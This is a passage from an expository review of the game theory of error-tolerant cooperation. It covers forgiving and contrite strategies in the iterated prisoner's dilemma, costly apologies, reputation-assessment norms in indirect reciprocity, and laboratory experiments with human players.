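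The third property is meant to protect a population over time. Unconditional cooperators do just as well among forgiving agents as the forgiving agents do, so their numbers can grow by chance until defectors find plenty of victims. Win-stay, lose-shift prevents this. If it defects by accident and its partner cooperates anyway, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, so the partners that tolerate the accident lose the most.

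### Which rules win in evolutionary simulations

Each of these comparisons involves only two rules. In an evolutionary simulation, many rules play each other, and those that score well become more common in the next generation.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran an influential simulation of this kind in 1992. They took 99 randomly chosen rules that respond only to the partner's last move and added one close to tit-for-tat, which cooperated with probability 0.99 after the partner cooperated and 0.01 after the partner defected. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes the results. Rules close to always-defect spread first by exploiting the indiscriminate cooperators. Once those cooperators became scarce, the defectors earned little from each other, and the tit-for-tat-like rule displaced them. But it handled errors badly, so a rule close to generous tit-for-tat with *q* =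 1/3 replaced it. When no rule near tit-for-tat was present at the start, most runs ended in defection.

In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), Patrick Grim repeated the experiment with 121 rules and the same 1 percent noise. The tit-for-tat-like rule had effectively eliminated the defectors by generation 250. More generous rules then replaced it, with *q* at 0.1, 0.2 and finally 0.3, where evolution stopped. Grim noted that an error-free tit-for-tat player would have blocked this succession, because generosity gains nothing when there are no accidental defections to forgive.

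Grim's replication exposed a weakness in the method. The winning rule fell to less than a trillionth of its original share before recovering. It survived because the simulation never rounds small fractions down to zero, but a real population would need hundreds of trillions of members for the rule to survive. Grim then placed the players on a grid, where each one played its neighbors and copied the most successful. This favored forgiving about two defections in three, compared with one in three in the original result. The favored rate of forgiveness therefore depends on who meets whom as well as on the payoffs.

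Nowak and Sigmund's second study, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), let rules respond to both players' last moves. Each of 40 runs began with a population that cooperated at random, and a new rule appeared about every 100 generations. Brembs reports that more than 80 percent of the runs ended with a rule close to win-stay, lose-shift. In one example the four numbers were 0.999, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.946. The extremes, 0.999 and 0.001, correspond to errors on 0.1 percent of moves. The last number is slightly below 1, which helps against constant defectors, as described above.

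Win-stay, lose-shift can't take over a population of defectors by itself. Sigmund explains that a harsher rule, such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger, must displace them first. Its success also depends on the cost of cooperation relative to the benefit. Baek and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with all 16 deterministic memory-one rules and 1 percent errors. When the cost was low, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common rule, at 26 percent against 11 percent for always-defect. When the cost was high, always-defect had 27 percent and win-stay, lose-shift had 8 percent. Always-defect overtook win-stay, lose-shift when the cost was a little under half the benefit. Generous tit-for-tat needed an even lower cost. Among rules that respond only to the partner's last move, selection favored a generous one only when the cost was below about a quarter of the benefit.

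Zagorsky and colleagues simulated the turn-taking game with all 26 deterministic rules that need at most two internal states, enough to remember whether to cooperate or defect next. They set the error rate at 5 percent, had each pair play 100 rounds, and started from 10,000 random mixtures of rules. The table shows where the populations settled when players gave up 1 point each time they cooperated.

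| Benefit to the partner | Mixture led by Forgiver | Grim trigger | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

At a benefit of 3, Forgiver made up 83 percent of the cooperative mixture. The rest was mostly rules that cooperate almost unconditionally, with some tit-for-tat. At this benefit, two Forgiver players earned 87 percent of the maximum payoff, compared with 52 percent for two tit-for-tat players and 53 percent for two win-stay players.

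The same outcomes appeared at error rates of 1 and 10 percent, but the cooperative one was harder to reach at the higher rate. Although more frequent errors give agents more reason to forgive, they also make a forgiving population easier for defectors to invade. In a very long game, Forgiver can keep out constant defectors only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds (2 + *e* − *e*²)/(1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the error rate. The required ratio is 2.05 at 1 percent errors, 2.28 at 5 percent and 2.61 at 10 percent.

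Forgiver's win also depended partly on which rules it competed against. The limit to deterministic rules excluded generous tit-for-tat. The limit to two states excluded tit-for-two-tats, which needs a third state to record a first defection, and contrite tit-for-tat, a three-state rule that tracks which player was at fault.

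## Theory: rules that track fault, and apologies that carry a cost

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a deliberate cheat as often as it forgives an honest agent whose job crashed. Other rules track who is at fault, so an agent can punish a defection without starting a cycle of retaliation and accept punishment for its own defections.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in a 1986 book on the evolution of rights and cooperation. Robert Boyd took up the idea in 1989, and Boerlijst and colleagues later compared it with competing strategies in detail.

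Contrite tit-for-tat gives each agent a standing, good or bad, which can change from day to day. Both agents start in good standing. An agent that cooperates is in good standing afterwards. An agent that defects is in bad standing afterwards unless it was provoked, meaning that it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. An agent following the rule cooperates except when provoked.

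| Day | A | B | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | good | good |
| 2 | D (crash) | C | bad | good |
| 3 | C | D | good | good |
| 4 | C | C | good | good |

On day three A cooperates because it is in bad standing, while B defects without losing its good standing. A then has no grounds to retaliate on day four, so the quarrel ends after one retaliation. Each agent earns 5 points instead of 6 over days two and three, so they share the loss from the crash equally.

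Both agents gain by following the rule. When B punishes A, it earns 5 instead of 3 and loses nothing later. Under plain tit-for-tat, the same punishment starts a cycle of alternating retaliation, so B would do better to ignore the defection if the chance of another day is above two in three. A does better to accept the punishment promptly if the chance of another day is above one in three. Cooperating on day three earns it 0 and then 3, while waiting a day earns it 1 and then 0.

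Sugden showed that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable when agents occasionally make execution errors, so no rare newcomer using another rule can do better against it. It spreads among constant defectors just as well as tit-for-tat does, and doesn't need a harsher rule to spread first. In 100 simulations that Boerlijst and colleagues started from a population of defectors, contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 when the temptation payoff was 5.5. When the payoff was 3.5, they took over in 71, and win-stay, lose-shift or its variants took over in another 20. When agents took turns to move, every run ended with contrite tit-for-tat or a similar rule.

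The rule needs more bookkeeping than a short log of moves. Suppose two agents have been taking turns defecting for a month. Only the agent that defected first falls into bad standing, and last week's log doesn't show which one that was. Each agent therefore has to update both standings every day.

### When the agents disagree about what happened

All of this assumes that both agents see the same moves. Suppose A delivers on day two, but B's system loses the file and B records a defection.

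| Day | A | B | How A sees it | How B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | Both cooperated | A defected |
| 3 | C | D | B defected without cause | B punished A, and A accepted it |
| 4 | D | C | A punished B, and B accepted it | A defected without cause |
| 5 | C | D | B defected without cause | B punished A, and A accepted it |

Neither agent records itself as being in bad standing, so neither acts contritely. They take turns defecting until another error interrupts the pattern, as two tit-for-tat players would.

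Generosity works here because it doesn't require the agents to agree on who was at fault. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both recover from a misreading the same way they recover from a crash.

Boerlijst and colleagues suggested a rule that keeps some of the benefits of standing and still works under both kinds of error. Prudent Pavlov mostly plays win-stay, lose-shift, but after any defection it waits for two days of mutual defection before it cooperates again. The agent tracks a label for its own defections only, so the two agents cannot disagree about it. It also resists constant defectors better, because it cooperates with them every third day instead of every second, which holds their average to 2.33 points. But two days of mutual defection follow every accident.

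Contrition therefore suits agents that read the same log, while a generous rule is safer when each agent keeps its own log and messages can go missing.

### Correcting one's own mistakes

An agent usually knows more about its own accidents than about its partner's. Yi and colleagues built a rule on this difference, under which the agent normally plays tit-for-tat. If it defects by mistake, it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. It switches back once both have cooperated, or if the partner keeps defecting while the agent cooperates.

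If both agents use the rule and A's job crashes on day two, play runs CC, DC, DD, CD, CC. On day three A plays the opposite of B's previous move and defects again, while B retaliates for the crash. On day four A again plays the opposite of B's previous move and cooperates, while B copies A's defection from day three. On day five B copies A's cooperation, and both agents are cooperating again.

A's second defection protects the rule from exploitation. If A cooperated on day three, the log would look like one that B could have produced by defecting against a tit-for-tat player, so B could exploit any forgiveness A showed at that point. By defecting again, A enters a sequence that only its own mistake can begin, so B can't trigger the forgiving part of the rule at will. Yi and colleagues note that an agent can announce the whole strategy in advance without risk.

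The agent needs a two-day memory to compare what tit-for-tat prescribed yesterday with what it did. Yi and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic rules with a two-day memory. Only four of them recover from errors, resist exploitation and keep unconditional cooperators in check. No deterministic rule with a one-day memory does all three. The four differ only in what they do after both agents err on the same day.

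In a simulated population with the 16 deterministic memory-one rules and a 1 percent error rate, the new rule took over almost completely in 99.3 percent of the starting mixtures. The competitors did not include generous tit-for-tat, because it is not deterministic.

Yi and colleagues also describe their rule as resilient to perception errors, provided these are much rarer than execution errors. The agents' logs match again two days after a misreading, but by then the agents are taking turns defecting, and they need another error to stop.

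### Friendly rivals

Murase and Baek (2020) generalize this search in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, which distinguishes partner strategies from rival strategies. A partner strategy earns full cooperation with a copy of itself, and if another player's defection pushes the partner's score below the full-cooperation level, the defector's score falls below that level too. A rival strategy never scores less than its opponent in the long run. Generous tit-for-tat can be a partner, and always-defect is a rival. A friendly rival is both, even when execution errors occur.

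No deterministic rule with a one-day memory is a friendly rival, and only eight with a two-day memory are. There are about 18 quintillion rules with a three-day memory, too many to test one by one, so Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to test them in groups. They found about 7 trillion friendly rivals, or one rule in 2.6 million.

They picked out one friendly rival, CAPRI, because its instructions fit in a sentence. The agent cooperates while both have been cooperating, accepts punishment for a lone defection of its own, punishes a partner's lone defection once, returns to cooperation if either agent cooperates during a spell of mutual defection, and otherwise defects. After a crash, two CAPRI agents play CC, DC, CD, CC, as two contrite agents do. No friendly rival can recover faster, since the victim must retaliate at least once to avoid exploitation.

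CAPRI tracks fault without standing labels by using a third day of memory instead. With only two days, an agent that has just punished a first offense has the same log as one whose partner defects every second day. With the third, the agent can see whether the pair was cooperating before the offense.

Murase and Baek's guarantee holds against any partner strategy, regardless of its memory length or the exact payoffs. In their evolutionary simulations, CAPRI dominated rules that respond only to the partner's last move, across nearly the whole range of benefits, population sizes and error rates. It also beat the combination of tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat.

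But CAPRI forgives few mistakes, according to its published table of moves. If a partner playing ordinary tit-for-tat defects once by accident, the CAPRI agent punishes it, and the partner responds with another defection. That falls under CAPRI's "otherwise defect" rule, and four days after the accident both agents are defecting every day. One misreading between two CAPRI agents leads to the same result. Only an accidental act of cooperation can then end the mutual defection. A contrite agent in either situation would keep earning 2.5 points a day.

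The table compares how pairs of agents using the same rule cope with a single error. Each loss is the total for both agents at the usual payoffs.

| Rule | What the agent must remember | Points lost to one execution error | Result of one perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | Two days | 1 | No loss |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Both agents' standing | 2 | Alternating defections |
| CAPRI | Three days | 2 | Mutual defection |
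| Generous tit-for-tat, *q* = 1/3 | One day | 3 on average | 2 points lost on average |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One day | 5 | 5 points lost |
| Tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat | Two days | 6 | Alternating defections |
| Prudent Pavlov | One day and a label for its own defections | 9 | 9 points lost |

The rules hardest to exploit recover worst from a misreading. Tit-for-two-tats is the easiest of the rules to exploit, and it has the smallest losses in both columns.

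### Noisy tournaments

Agents rarely get to choose partners that use the same rule, so it matters how these rules perform against others. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift. The code on the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *Coping With Noise* page (1996) implements the entrants from Axelrod's second tournament, which suggests that the paper tested the three rules against those entrants.

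Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation when the other players had adapted. They also found that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

Contrition repairs only the agent's own mistakes unless the partner also has some way to make peace, while generosity repairs both agents' mistakes. When a contrite agent accidentally defects against a tit-for-tat player, it accepts one retaliation and both return to cooperation. When the tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the contrite agent punishes it, the tit-for-tat player answers with another defection, and the retaliation continues.

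Most recent tournaments use Axelrod-Python, an open-source library with more than 200 strategies. According to its *Include noise* documentation, the software flips moves after the players choose them. These tournaments therefore test strategies only against execution errors, not against the misreadings that defeat contrition.

Knight and colleagues added noise to their field of 272 strategies. The highest-placed of Axelrod's original entrants finished 16th without noise, fifth with 1 percent noise, and third with 5 percent. They suggest that some entrants had elaborate rules for handling defections that were of little use in the cooperative field of the original tournament.

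A strategy's ranking depends heavily on which others enter, even without noise. Knight and colleagues added newcomers from the library to the original field in every combination of up to four. Tit-for-tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. But in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies.

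Teams can distort the results further. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) recounts how a Southampton University team entered 60 programs in a 2004 competition. The programs recognized one another and sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's, and the team took the top three places. Au and Nau faced similar tactics in a noisy competition with 165 programs in 2005. Their program, DBS, learns how its partner normally responds and treats a departure from the pattern as an accident unless it persists. It came third, behind two programs that gained points from helper programs.

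Glynatsi and Knight tried to average out such effects by running more than 11,000 noisy tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies and a random noise level between 0 and 100 percent. Tit-for-two-tats had the third-best median rank overall. But the leading strategies owed their ranks to the tournaments with noise above 50 percent, where a program's chosen move is reversed more often than not.

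In the 5,661 tournaments with noise below 50 percent, tit-for-two-tats dropped out of the top 15. Grim, listed as Grudger, came fourth, and always-defect came 15th. Noise still averaged about 25 percent in this group, so the result doesn't show that holding grudges scores well when accidents are rare. DBS, a strategy designed for noise, ranked highly only in tournaments without noise.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) conclude in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, a later version of the study, that no strategy yet performs well across diverse settings. Their advice includes being generous when there is noise and adjusting to how much the other entrants cooperate. A designer therefore can't rely on past tournament rankings to find the best rule for a new group of agents.

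### Apologies that carry a cost

A contrite agent makes amends by cooperating while its partner defects, so it earns 0 points and its partner earns 5. Together they earn 5 points that day instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated. If the offender could transfer points to the victim directly, a second defection would not be needed.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulates payments of this kind. In its game, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2, and a match lasts ten rounds on average. Before play, one agent can pay 0.25 points to propose that both cooperate in every round. An agent that breaks the agreement owes its partner 4 points, and the agreement ends.

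Without apologies, the most successful strategy was to propose an agreement, keep it, and defect for the rest of the match if it broke. This revenge raised the overall level of cooperation, but it also let a single mistake end cooperation between two honest agents. If each agent errs in 10 percent of rounds, their average agreement lasts less than four rounds.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let an agent that defects apologize by paying its partner, after which the agreement continues. Fakes can exploit this by entering agreements, defecting in every round and apologizing each time. The table gives the points per round when a fake meets an honest agent, ignoring errors and the cost of proposing. Two honest agents earn 1 each.

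| Price of an apology | Fake | Honest partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

A fake saves 1 point a round by not cooperating, so it still gains if it gives up less than 1 point to apologize. With apologies that small, fakes took over the population, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge had achieved without apologies. The apology must be slightly larger than 1 point, about 1.19, to hold off fakes that only accept other agents' proposals and so never give up the 0.25 points.

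An honest agent can afford a high apology price because it apologizes only for accidents and receives the same payment when its partner makes a mistake. Honest agents that apologized and forgave did best when the price was between the cost of cooperating (1) and the penalty for breaking an agreement (4). Above 4, letting the agreement end costs less than apologizing. At the 10 percent error rate, apologizing still remained the leading strategy up to a price of about 7, above which revenge led again.

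The results were similar when each agent chose how much to offer and how much to demand. Agents that demanded more than they would offer themselves always did badly. Apologies mattered more when errors were frequent, and less when cooperation brought only a small benefit. Free apologies changed little, because accepting them amounts to forgiving unconditionally.

Payment is automatic in the model, so these results don't cover an offender that promises to pay and then fails to. The cost also doesn't have to be a transfer. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, an evolutionary study of guilt, reports that apologies can help agents recover from mistakes if they are costly, impossible to fake, or some combination of the two.

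The agreement itself also seems to matter. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a later summary of this research, reports that apologies are uncommon between agents that have made no commitment to each other, especially when apologizing is costly.

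## Theory: how a bad reputation is cleared

Contrition and apologies restore cooperation between two agents that will meet again. In a large market, A may never meet B again, and its next partner may be a stranger that knows only A's record. Cooperation can still benefit agents in such a population if they help those that have helped others, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity. But A's accidental defection then changes how every agent treats it, and A has to repair its reputation with agents it never defected against.

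### Four assessment rules

Most models of indirect reciprocity use a one-sided version of the donation game. In each round, two agents are picked at random, and only one of them, the donor, decides whether to give up *c* so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger benefit *b*. Every agent has a good or bad label, and donors normally help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Observers then use their assessment rule to give the donor a new label, while the recipient keeps its old one.

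*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares four well-known rules. In the table, 1 means an act earns the donor a good label and 0 means it earns a bad one.

| Rule | Cooperates with good | Defects on good | Cooperates with bad | Defects on bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
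| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose A tries to help a good recipient, but A's job crashes. All four rules label A bad. The next table shows how A can clear that label on its next turn as donor, and what happens to E, a good agent that is assigned A as its recipient before then.

| Rule | Acts that clear A's label | E refuses A | E helps A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Helping anyone | E becomes bad | E stays good |
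| Simple standing | Helping anyone, or refusing a bad agent | E stays good | E stays good |
| Shunning | Helping a good agent | E becomes bad | E becomes bad |
| Stern judging | Helping a good agent, or refusing a bad one | E stays good | E becomes bad |

Under shunning, E gets a bad label whatever it does. A is as likely to be a recipient in its next round as a donor, so on average it gives one other agent a bad label before it can clear its own. That agent then does the same to another. The number of bad labels therefore doesn't tend to shrink, and every new accident adds to it. Image scoring has the same problem as long as donors refuse bad recipients, because each refusal gives the donor a bad label.

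*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives an equation for the share of agents labelled good when everyone follows the same rule. If donors help only good recipients and observers mislabel 1 percent of donors, the share settles at 99 percent under simple standing and stern judging, and at 50 percent under image scoring and shunning.

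### What a bad label costs

Under simple standing or stern judging, an agent A with a bad label can expect one refusal before its next turn as donor, so it loses *b* on average. Refusing a good recipient saves A only *c*, which is less than *b*, so A ends up worse off. Once it has a bad label, A gains by repairing it, because A gives up *c* to help a good agent and regains a label worth *b*. A single good act can therefore clear a bad label completely without making defection worthwhile. This assumes that A can't return under a new name, which is often possible in online markets.

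The same arithmetic undermines image scoring. If E refuses to help A, it saves *c* but loses more than *c* from the bad label it receives. E therefore does better to help A, and defectors go unpunished. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* traces image scoring to Nowak and Sigmund and reports that later theorists showed it can't keep cooperation stable once agents make errors.

Pires and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each of which could always help, always refuse, or help only good recipients. Agents tended to copy strategies that earned more. The model was built to test the rules that language models apply, but it also covers the four standard rules. With *b* at five times *c* and error rates of 1 percent, cooperation averaged about 96 percent under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning. Simple standing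 probably trails stern judging because it labels agents that help everyone as good, and defectors can exploit those agents.

### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule of this kind that can sustain cooperation. They let the new label depend on the donor's own current label as well as on its act and the recipient's label. That gives eight situations to judge, plus four in which a donor must decide whether to help, or 4,096 combinations in all. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, keep nearly everyone cooperating and resist any rare newcomer that acts differently. They share four principles:

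- A good agent that helps a good agent stays good.
- Any agent that refuses a good agent becomes bad.
- A good agent that refuses a bad agent stays good (justified punishment).
- A bad agent that helps a good agent becomes good (redemption).

Simple standing and stern judging are both on the list. Image scoring and shunning aren't, because neither allows justified punishment.

The principles determine the agent's label in five of the eight situations. In the other three, a good agent helps a bad one, a bad agent helps another bad one, or a bad agent refuses to help another bad one. Each of these acts can earn either label, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021) explains that these three situations are too rare to matter when almost everyone is good.

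### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public, meaning everyone consults the same list of labels. When reputations are private, each agent keeps its own list and makes its own mistakes, so events that are rare under public reputations become common.

Suppose E misreads a log and thinks A is bad, while everyone else thinks A is good. Another agent, F, then helps A. Under stern judging, E gives F a bad label for helping a bad agent, while the others give F a good one. E now disagrees with them about two agents. If E refuses A, the others will label E bad. Under simple standing, everyone gives F a good label, so the disagreement doesn't spread.

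*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) calculates how long a population takes to recover from a single disagreement about an agent's reputation if nothing else goes wrong. Under simple standing, the population always recovers, in a time proportional to the number of agents. Under stern judging, the formula gives about 175 rounds for 50 agents, but in one case in 50 the population never recovers, and one agent and all the others regard each other as bad forever.

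A real population doesn't go 175 rounds without a new error. In the evolutionary simulations, 50 agents misread 5 percent of the acts they see, which creates about two new errors every round. Labels under stern judging end up random, so a constant defector is as likely to be labeled good as an honest agent.

The table shows how the leading eight differ and how they performed in those simulations. Each rule competed against unconditional cooperators and constant defectors, with *b* set to five times *c*. The last column gives the rule's average share of the population.

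| Rule | Good agent helps bad agent | Bad agent helps bad agent | Bad agent refuses bad agent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | under 1% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | under 1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | under 1% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | under 1% |
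| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 50%, without cooperation |

The four rules that nearly vanished all let a bad agent clear its label by refusing to help another bad agent. Two defectors can then restore their reputations by refusing each other, which they would have done anyway. Helping a good agent is better evidence of reform because the helper gives up some of its own payoff. Consistent standing did best, but even under that rule average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent.

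Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, report more favorable results for simple standing. They found that L1, L3, L4 and L7 keep cooperation close to its maximum when labeling errors are rare, because observers who disagree about a recipient still agree that helping it was good. Consistent standing reached only about 80 percent. But when errors are rare, the four more cooperative rules are stable only if *b* is less than twice *c*. Above that, unconditional cooperators can invade. Hilbe and colleagues used a *b*/*c* ratio of five, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Both found that stern judging fails.

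The main dispute is over how to judge a good agent that helps a bad one. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* concludes that under private assessment a successful rule must count this as good, or cooperators lose their good reputations. Counting it as bad spreads disagreement, but it also exposes agents that help indiscriminately, which is why the consistent standing rule resisted them so well.

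Image scoring avoids the dispute because the recipient's label never affects the donor's. In Pires and colleagues' model, cooperation stayed at a moderate level under a rule close to image scoring when reputations became private. Under a rule close to stern judging, which performed best with public reputations, cooperation fell to almost zero.

### More forgiving observers and graded scores

Generosity fixes many problems between two agents, so it is natural to try it for clearing a bad reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions. In one, an observer about to give a bad label sometimes gives a good one instead. In the other, a donor about to refuse a recipient sometimes helps it.

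Forgiveness in labeling made things worse because each observer forgives privately and at random, so its list comes to differ from the others'. In a mixed population where a third of the agents followed L1, a 5 percent chance of forgiveness raised the rate at which those agents judged each other bad from 11.6 to 12.5 percent. It also raised the rate at which they mistook constant defectors for good agents from 7.5 to 13.9 percent. When the agents could change strategies, the defectors' average share rose from 66 to 79 percent.

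Forgiving acts did less harm because everyone can see them. Still, only L7 benefited, with its share rising from 24 to 27 percent. Under four of the leading eight norms, a good agent that helps a bad one loses both the payoff it gives up to help and its own good label. Generous tit-for-tat has no such penalty.

Graded scores worked better than labels. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues replaced each label with a score from −5 to 5. An agent gains a point for an act that counts as good under the rule and loses one for an act that counts as bad. Agents treat anyone with a score of zero or above as good. If A has the top score, an accident lowers it to 4 and nobody refuses A, so a misreading by one observer rarely starts a dispute.

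With these scores, L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80 percent of the population on average, and L8 almost 70 percent. For L1, L2 and L7, cooperation stayed at around 85 percent even when agents misread one act in ten. L3 to L6 still lost to defectors, since even on a finer scale defectors can restore their reputations by refusing each other. The researchers therefore propose a further principle, that a bad agent should never earn credit for refusing another bad agent.

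The buffer also protects cheats, since an agent with a score of 5 can refuse five good recipients in a row and still count as good. An agent at −5 needs five approved acts before others help it again. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues found that a moderate number of grades produced the most cooperation. Adding too few grades can make a strategy less common, as when moving from two grades to three cut L2's share of the population from 89 to 46 percent.

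Another option is to remove the disagreement. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail with private information may work when agents share and discuss what they saw. For software agents, this could mean a common log with one published label per agent. A mistake in that log would affect everyone's view of A, but A would know which label it had to clear.

### Reputation in groups

When work needs more than two agents, a donor can't reward one partner without rewarding the others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a public goods game for groups of three. Each agent either contributes 1 point to a common pool or keeps it. The pool is multiplied by a factor *R* and divided equally among all three, including any that contributed nothing. Labels are public, and new groups are formed at random each round.

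Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a way of acting on it. With *R* = 2, they found 656 stable pairs that sustain some cooperation. At *R* = 1.1, where contributing yields little, 128 remained. These 128 also achieved the highest payoffs, more than 90 percent of the maximum with error rates of 2 percent. All 128 follow a principle the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt": a player contributes when both partners are good, but a good player contributes nothing when exactly one partner is bad.

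The principle fixes five of the twelve entries in the assessment rule:

- Contributing alongside two good partners earns a good label, whether the agent was good or bad before (two entries).
- Withholding from two good partners earns a bad label in both cases (two entries).
- A good agent that withholds when exactly one partner is bad stays good (one entry).

The other seven entries can take either value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules, each with one stable way of acting. The principle is necessary only for the most robust pairs. The 528 other stable pairs at *R* = 2 sustain some cooperation without it, although the paper's abstract calls it necessary for cooperation.

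Defectors are rare in a cooperative population, so two of them seldom land in the same group. If agents stopped contributing only when both partners were bad, they would almost never punish a lone defector. Stopping when just one partner is bad does punish lone defectors, though it also hurts the good partner.

An agent can still repair a single accident quickly. Suppose A fails to contribute by mistake and next joins two good agents. They withhold their contributions, while A contributes and regains its good label. With *R* = 2, A loses a third of a point that round and each partner gains two thirds, compared with 1 point each if all three had contributed. This is the group form of contrition. The accident leads to three missed contributions in total, one by A and one by each partner.

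A bad reputation is much harder to clear when most agents already have one. Wei and colleagues found that 12 of the 128 pairs can trap a population in that state. In all 12, a bad agent with two bad partners stays bad whatever it does, and a bad agent with one bad partner stays bad if it withholds. Under some of the 12, a bad agent can recover only by contributing alongside two good partners. If 10 percent of agents are good, it meets two of them in only one group in a hundred. When the share of good agents falls below a threshold, mistakes and accidents destroy good labels faster than bad agents can earn them, until almost everyone is bad and nobody contributes.

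Bad agents recover a good reputation more easily when agents interact in pairs, because a bad agent needs to meet only one good partner. If 10 percent of agents are good, this happens in one meeting in ten, and each recovery creates another good partner for others to help. But Hilbe and colleagues found that if every agent starts out bad under L7, no one ever recovers, because there is no good agent to help. In the standard pairwise model, observers occasionally give a good label by mistake, which is enough to restart cooperation.

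The trap in groups also depends on observers wrongly giving bad labels much more often than they wrongly give good ones. Wei and colleagues demonstrated the trap with a ratio of 500 to 1. In the set of pairs where they varied this ratio, the trap disappeared at about 20 to 1 or lower. They recommend limiting false accusations and giving bad agents a fair chance to recover even when good partners are scarce. A designer could provide that chance by letting a bad agent earn a good label for contributing in any group, since the principle leaves those entries open.

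## Experiments with people

People in experiments choose their own rules, unlike the agents discussed so far, which followed given ones. Their play therefore shows how real decision-makers respond to a first defection and whether that response improves their payoffs.

### A repeated game with errors

Fudenberg and colleagues ran their experiment with 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. Pairs of players played the donation game anonymously by computer. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session, so the benefit was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost. After every round the match continued with probability 7/8. Matches lasted about eight rounds on average, and nobody met the same partner twice.

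In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. In two control groups with the highest benefit, it reversed one move in sixteen or none. Players knew these odds in advance.

The table covers each player's last four matches, when they had already had some practice. The leniency column shows how often players cooperated right after a partner's first defection, when both had cooperated until then. The last column shows how often players who had started punishing went back to cooperating in the next round.

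| Benefit / cost | Moves reversed | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Return rate after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The paper reports leniency at the lowest benefit as 17 percent in its text and 29 percent in its table. Both figures are far below those for the other noisy sessions. Constant defection is the only equilibrium at that benefit, so players had little reason to be lenient.

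Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players in games with errors were lenient in 63 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 42 percent in games without errors. Most of the error-free games came from earlier experiments with shorter matches, which may explain part of the gap. The fairest comparison is among the groups with a benefit of 4, where leniency was 42 percent without errors and 66 or 77 percent with them. Many players wrote afterwards that they had taken a partner's first defection to be an error.

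Players were less willing to resume cooperation once they had begun to punish. Even the group that returned to cooperation most often did so less than half the time, although this measure includes cases where the partner was still defecting. "Slow to anger" therefore fits the results better than "fast to forgive". Camerer and others repeated Fudenberg and colleagues' study in 2016 and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

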